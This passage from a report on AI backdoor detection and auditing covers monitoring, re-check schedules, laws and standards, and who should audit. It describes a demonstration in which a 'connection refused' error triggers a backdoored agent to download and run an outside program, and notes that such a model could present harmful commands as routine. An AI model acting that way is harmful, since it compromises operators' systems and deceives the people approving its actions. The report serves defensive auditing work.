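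An operator can reduce false alerts by sending people only the alerts that could lead to serious harm. If 1% of requests cause the agent to run a command or send data outside the company, monitoring only those would reduce 10,000 false alerts to about 100. The operator would then miss harm in the answers themselves, such as bad advice. A slower automatic check, such as running the request again on an independent model, could remove more of the remaining false alerts.

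### When to repeat which checks

According to Pogorelec, Microsoft's security team recommends comparing the weights of every version of a model with those of its declared original before deployment and after each update. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (10 November 2026) adds that advanced AI agents can find unusual edits to weights.

The same principle extends to other changes. The table separates the checks that research or published advice supports directly from those that follow by reasoning:

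| What changed | Checks with support from a source | Checks that follow by reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| New or updated weights | Compare with the declared original (Pogorelec); verify the signature (Zeng and colleagues) | Repeat the attack tests and backdoor scans, since any behaviour may have changed |
| Fine-tuning by the customer | Compare with the model before fine-tuning (Zeng and colleagues); test the adapted model (*BadBone*) | Check that the model still refuses what it refused before |
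| Compression | Scan the compressed version (*Quantization Backdoors*) | Repeat a sample of the attack tests |
| System prompt or chat template | – | Compare hashes of the text; repeat jailbreak and hijacking tests |
| Tools or data sources | Test triggers that arrive through tools (Zeng and colleagues) | Repeat hijacking tests with the new tools; review permissions |
| Agent software | Test in the new command format (Zeng and colleagues) | Repeat hijacking tests |
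| Chips or serving software | Run an identity test (Chauvin and colleagues); test on the real chip (*HAMLOCK*) | Compare outputs on the old and new hardware |
| Possible unannounced change by a provider | Run an identity test (Gao and colleagues) | If it finds a difference, repeat the main attack tests |
| New attack or trigger becomes known | Write new attacks for this system (CAISI) | Search old logs for signs of the attack |

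A company can only react to events it hears about, so it also needs some scheduled checks. Chauvin and colleagues used their method to monitor 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. Their results for six of these providers show 36 likely changes in about 31 endpoint-years, or 1.2 per endpoint per year. Rates for individual providers ranged from 0.8 to 2.2.

If changes occur at random at the average rate, an endpoint has about a 25% chance of changing at least once within three months of an audit, and about a 68% chance within a year. Many changes may be harmless updates to software or hardware, but a customer who relies on a yearly audit will usually end up using a slightly different endpoint from the one the auditors tested.

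Identity tests can run hourly because they take very few resources, but a full red-teaming exercise every hour would be impractical. A company could instead run a fixed set of attacks at every release and bring in people to write new attacks when the product gains important abilities. It should also bring them in at regular intervals even if the product hasn't changed, because attackers will have learned more. No formula gives the right interval, but an agent that can transfer money justifies more frequent tests than one that suggests recipes.

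### Limiting what an undetected backdoor can do

All these checks can miss a backdoor. A company can reduce the damage in advance by limiting what the system is allowed to do, which helps even if no one finds the trigger.

TechRadar describes a Lazarus demonstration in which an agent was asked to repair a web server. The agent worked normally for three turns, until the server returned a "connection refused" error. This error was the trigger, and the model issued a terminal command to download and run an external program. The command was short, but the program could have been any size. Zeng and colleagues note that the scale of such an attack therefore depends on the agent's permissions and hardly at all on how many neurons the attacker edited.

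Four restrictions from Microsoft's advice would each have made this attack harder:

- The operator gives the agent only the permissions it needs for its task. If an agent that repairs one server has no passwords for the others, the attacker can't steal them from it.
- Commands run in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that the operator can delete afterwards. The downloaded program then can't reach the company's other files.
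- The network blocks outgoing connections except to approved addresses. In this case, the agent couldn't have downloaded the program at all.
- A person approves actions with serious consequences, such as running commands or changing permissions.

The restrictions have weaknesses. An agent that installs software needs access to the places where software is published, and an attacker may be able to put a program there. People who approve hundreds of commands a day will probably stop reading them closely, so it is better to ask for approval rarely. It is also better to show the person the exact command, because a backdoored model could describe a harmful command as routine.

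Permissions also don't help if the harmful action looks like part of the job. A coding agent has to be allowed to write code, so a backdoor that makes it add a subtle security flaw stays within that permission. As with the bank's loan model, the company needs a separate check on the result, such as a code review by people or by software from a different supplier.

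## What do laws and standards require of testers and auditors?

Companies voluntarily run most of the checks described so far. By December 2026, several laws required them to test or audit some AI systems but let them choose most of the tests. None of the laws discussed here sets a maximum attack success rate or requires a scan for backdoors.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts strict duties on *high-risk* systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or acts as a safety component in a machine. Its *Article 15* requires an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout the system's life. Where appropriate, providers (the companies that put such systems on the market) must also take measures against data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with pre-trained components used in training) and model evasion by adversarial inputs. The article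 doesn't use the word "backdoor", but attackers often use both kinds of poisoning to plant one.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act doesn't prescribe test methods. Suppose a company builds a tool for ranking job applicants by fine-tuning a language model from a public hub. To check for model poisoning, its testers could compare the downloaded model with the developer's release and scan it for backdoors. They could also screen the fine-tuning examples for data poisoning and test the finished tool for evasion using doctored CVs. If they leave out one of these measures, the company should be ready to argue that the measure wasn't appropriate for its system.

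Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers attacks under "cybersecurity" and errors and faults under "robustness", whereas in machine-learning research robust accuracy means accuracy under attack. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), Nolte and colleagues try to connect the legal terms to the technical ones and find shortcomings in the provisions. The Act also leaves unclear whether the benchmarks the Commission has to encourage include ones for resistance to attack, because the relevant sentence lists accuracy, robustness and "other relevant performance metrics" but not cybersecurity.

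The provider keeps most of the evidence on file. Annex IV of the Act requires test logs and signed, dated test reports, and Article 13 requires the customer's instructions to state the tested level of robustness and cybersecurity. The guide *Article 15*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, turns the duty into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the provider has completed and recorded robustness tests under difficult conditions. A provider could truthfully answer yes after a weak test. For most uses on the Act's high-risk list, the provider also assesses its own compliance, without an outside body.

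These duties did not yet apply in December 2026. Most were due to start in August, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July, postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems on the list of high-risk uses, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

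Delays to technical standards were one reason for the postponement. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have worked on a draft cybersecurity standard for AI, prEN 18282. A company that follows a *harmonised* standard can presume that it meets the matching legal requirement, but only once the standard is finished and the Commission has listed it in the EU's Official Journal. Without a harmonised standard, testers have to choose and defend their own methods.

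### Article 55 and the largest models

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, which by default include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers must evaluate these models with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols and tools. This includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing" to find and reduce systemic risks, according to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

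Article 55 does require providers to attack their models, and this testing must reflect the state of the art. A provider that only reran an old public set of attacks would struggle to meet that standard, since CAISI's new attacks worked far more often than existing ones on the same agent. But Article 55 doesn't set a number of attempts or a schedule. It also covers only systemic risks, and a hidden rule that favours one company's products probably wouldn't count as one.

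Many large providers have signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show compliance some other way. Article 55 alone would allow a provider's own staff to do all the testing, but signatories of the code are expected to have qualified independent evaluators test their models as well. They don't need outside evaluators if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they search for a suitable evaluator and can't find one.

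### NIST's taxonomy

In the United States, NIST, which ran the TrojAI tests, publishes *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2, 2025 edition), a taxonomy of attacks and defences. The guidance is voluntary and does not require any test result. But it discusses backdoors by name, along with poisoning, evasion, prompt injection and supply-chain attacks, so a customer can use its definitions in a contract to specify what a tester must look for.

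NIST lists defences but describes their design as ad hoc and fallible, partly because nobody has provably secure learning algorithms for many tasks. Defences can also reduce accuracy, and stronger attacks have broken many of them. NIST also discusses the undetectable backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues described. If those became practical, companies would have to rely on controlling who can access a model and where its components come from. When a company says it follows the taxonomy, a customer therefore learns which attacks it considered, but very little about how well its model resisted them.

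### State laws in Illinois and California

The main duties in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. From 1 January 2028, each company must publish a framework for managing *catastrophic risk* and hire an independent auditor every year. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in certain ways, such as through an unsupervised cyberattack. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's comparison of three state laws, notes that neither California nor New York requires independent audits.

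The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law's rules on frameworks and disclosure. The auditor's report must describe any material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls and explain the methods used. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The auditor can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, but the law doesn't specify whether that includes the weights. It also doesn't require the auditor to prompt the model.

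Still, some of what the auditor checks is relevant to backdoors. The framework must explain how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification, including by insiders. An auditor could examine who can edit the weights and whether the developer records their hashes. But if the framework doesn't call for backdoor scans, the auditor can find the developer fully compliant without any.

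The penalty for a first violation is at most $1 million, less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to need an audit. The public report may put more pressure on developers than the fine does. The law also doesn't cover one kind of attack that worries many buyers. Someone who edits ten neurons in a small open model and uploads the copy falls far below both thresholds.

California's AB 1405, signed on 9 September 2026, requires anyone to register with the state before offering or conducting a "covered AI audit" from January 2029 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). A covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. The law doesn't require any company to have such an audit.

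Two of its rules would nevertheless help readers of a backdoor audit. Auditors must describe the basis for any claim that their methods are accurate or reliable, though they may redact trade secrets. Each report must also list what the auditor didn't assess and any important gaps in access, so an auditor who needed the weights but didn't get them would have to disclose that. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's reporting rules instead.

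A companion law, *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026), comes closer to examining models. It requires a state agency to develop, by January 2028, procedures for designating *independent verification organisations* with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes it as a voluntary framework that takes effect on 1 January, so no developer has to hire such an organisation. But if someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, a court can treat an audit that followed the law's standards as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

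### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

Under the AI accord, as worded in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company promises controls to ensure that its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team checks that the controls work, an independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses them, and a board committee receives the reports. A backdoor that makes an agent download and run an attacker's program would defeat the purpose of the controls, but the external auditor's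 task is to assess the controls themselves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document does not establish a common auditor or specify a single testing method.

Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that voluntary commitments can gradually change what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign them. By early December, a White House task force had met the signatories and set a deadline for the external auditor, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

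| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | What it asks for | How often | Mentions backdoors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Law, applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Protective measures and documented tests, usually self-assessed | Throughout the system's life, at no fixed interval | No, but it names data and model poisoning |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | In application since August 2025 | Documented adversarial tests; the code of practice adds outside evaluators | No fixed interval | No |
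| NIST AI 100-2 | Voluntary guidance | Nothing; it defines attacks and defences | – | Yes |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, audits from January 2028 | An outside opinion on whether the developer followed its process | Every year | No |
| California AB 1405 | Law, registration compulsory from January 2029 | Standards for outside auditors and their reports | For every covered audit | No |
| California SB 813 | Law, state procedures due by January 2028 | Voluntary assessment by an approved organisation | No fixed interval for assessments | No |
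| White House accord | Signed, voluntary | Internal controls and an outside opinion on them | No fixed interval | No |

### Certifying a process and examining a model

The audits in Illinois, in AB 1405 and in the White House accord mainly concern processes. A process auditor checks whether the company requires staff to scan every release, whether its records show the scans, and whether anyone acted on the results. Certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, also cover the company's management system, not its models. To examine a model, an auditor tests a particular version and reports the results.

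Suppose a company releases 12 versions of a model in a year and scans each with a tool like Microsoft's. A process auditor could confirm all 12 scans and correctly conclude that the company followed its rules, even if the scanner missed the same backdoor every time. An auditor who spent a month on one version might find that backdoor, but would learn less about the other 11 versions and nothing about who can edit the weights.

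A process auditor could learn more by borrowing from blind audits and placing a model with a known backdoor among those waiting for a scan. The result would show whether the company's staff and tools can catch the backdoor, and what the staff do if they find it. None of the instruments in the table requires such a test.

### Who should do the auditing?

Developers' own teams have the best access. They know how their colleagues trained the model, can inspect the weights and data, and can test every version before release. But their employer loses money if they delay a product. They also can't be the only check against backdoors, because an insider who planted one might work on the same team or know which tests it runs.

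Outside firms are more independent, although the developer usually pays them. Illinois bars developers and auditors from having a financial interest in each other and bans fees that depend on the audit's result. AB 1405 bars auditors from evaluating their own work and from seeking a job with the company during an audit. Audit firms also can't assign anyone who, within the previous 12 months, had a major role at the company in the work being audited. These rules remove the most obvious conflicts, but an Illinois developer still chooses its auditor and can hire a more lenient one the next year. A public body could assign the auditors instead.

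An auditor's competence is harder to establish. According to Citizen Portal, the California Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier draft of AB 1405 as premature, because there were no objective standards for judging AI auditors and a registry might lend credibility to poor audits. The head of the Transparency Coalition, who supported the bill, compared it to audited financial statements and said businesses would not work without them. The Chamber has a point about backdoors, since no scanner has error rates that are known to hold for unfamiliar triggers. The lack of standards is a weaker argument against making auditors disclose their methods, because customers need that information to tell good auditors from bad ones.

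An outside evaluator may still depend on the company for resources. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The investigation used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, by the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney. METR used them on a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. Few evaluators could pay such a bill themselves, and if the two models shared a hidden flaw, it might have affected the analysis, though this doesn't show that the findings were wrong.

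Public institutes such as CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute don't rely on fees from developers, and CAISI's hijacking tests show they can find weaknesses that existing tests miss. But their access to models is often short and depends on developers' consent. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the June order asks developers for a month of access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. Entrants in Jane Street's puzzle had about three months and still missed two backdoors, though they had far fewer resources than a government.

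Government testing can also be secret. In September a coalition of advocacy groups objected that the federal framework for reviewing these models was confidential, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the president to publish it. Some details of a test have to stay secret or developers will train for them, but outsiders can't judge a review without knowing what kinds of weakness it covers. IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* summarises a broader criticism that the federal government will depend on companies' assurances until it can assess advanced models itself.

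The three kinds of auditor work better in different jobs than as substitutes for one another. Only the developer's staff can realistically test every version. Paid auditors can check that work and repeat part of it, and public institutes can examine the models that could do the most harm, if the law gives them enough time and access.

### Assurance levels

An AI audit can mean a week of prompting a model or months of examining its weights and training records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four *AI assurance levels* to make the difference clear. They range from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous verification designed to work even if the company tries to deceive its auditors. Someone worried about a malicious supplier would need an audit near the highest level, and even that could miss a cryptographic backdoor.

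AB 1405 lets accountants use their profession's standards when they audit AI systems. Those standards distinguish three kinds of work by how much the accountant concludes. In an *examination*, accountants gather enough evidence for a positive opinion. In a *review*, they do less and report whether they noticed anything that needs correcting. Under *agreed-upon procedures*, they carry out specified checks and report the findings without giving an opinion. An accountant might examine whether a company controls access to its model's weights. For a backdoor scan, agreed-upon procedures seem the most honest choice, because nobody knows enough about what scanners miss to support a positive opinion that a model has no backdoors.

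### How aviation fixes the evidence in advance

Aviation authorities can demand more exact evidence. The DO-178B standard, which Hayhurst and colleagues explain, assigns software a level according to the worst effect a failure could have on the aircraft. The level determines the coverage that tests must reach:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Strictest coverage required |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | MC/DC |
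| B | Hazardous | Branch |
| C | Major | Statement |
| D | Minor | None |

The developer and the inspector therefore know before testing starts what a complete set of tests must achieve. For the most critical software, someone other than the author must do much of the checking, but that person can work for the same company.

AI regulators have no coverage measure that tracks a network's faults closely enough to use in this way. They could still set the amount of testing in advance according to the possible harm. An agent that transfers money might need 10,000 attack attempts, new attacks from outside experts and a comparison of its weights with the original before every release, while a recipe assistant might need only a few hundred attempts. Regulators would have to leave the choice of attacks open, because developers would soon prepare their models for any fixed list.
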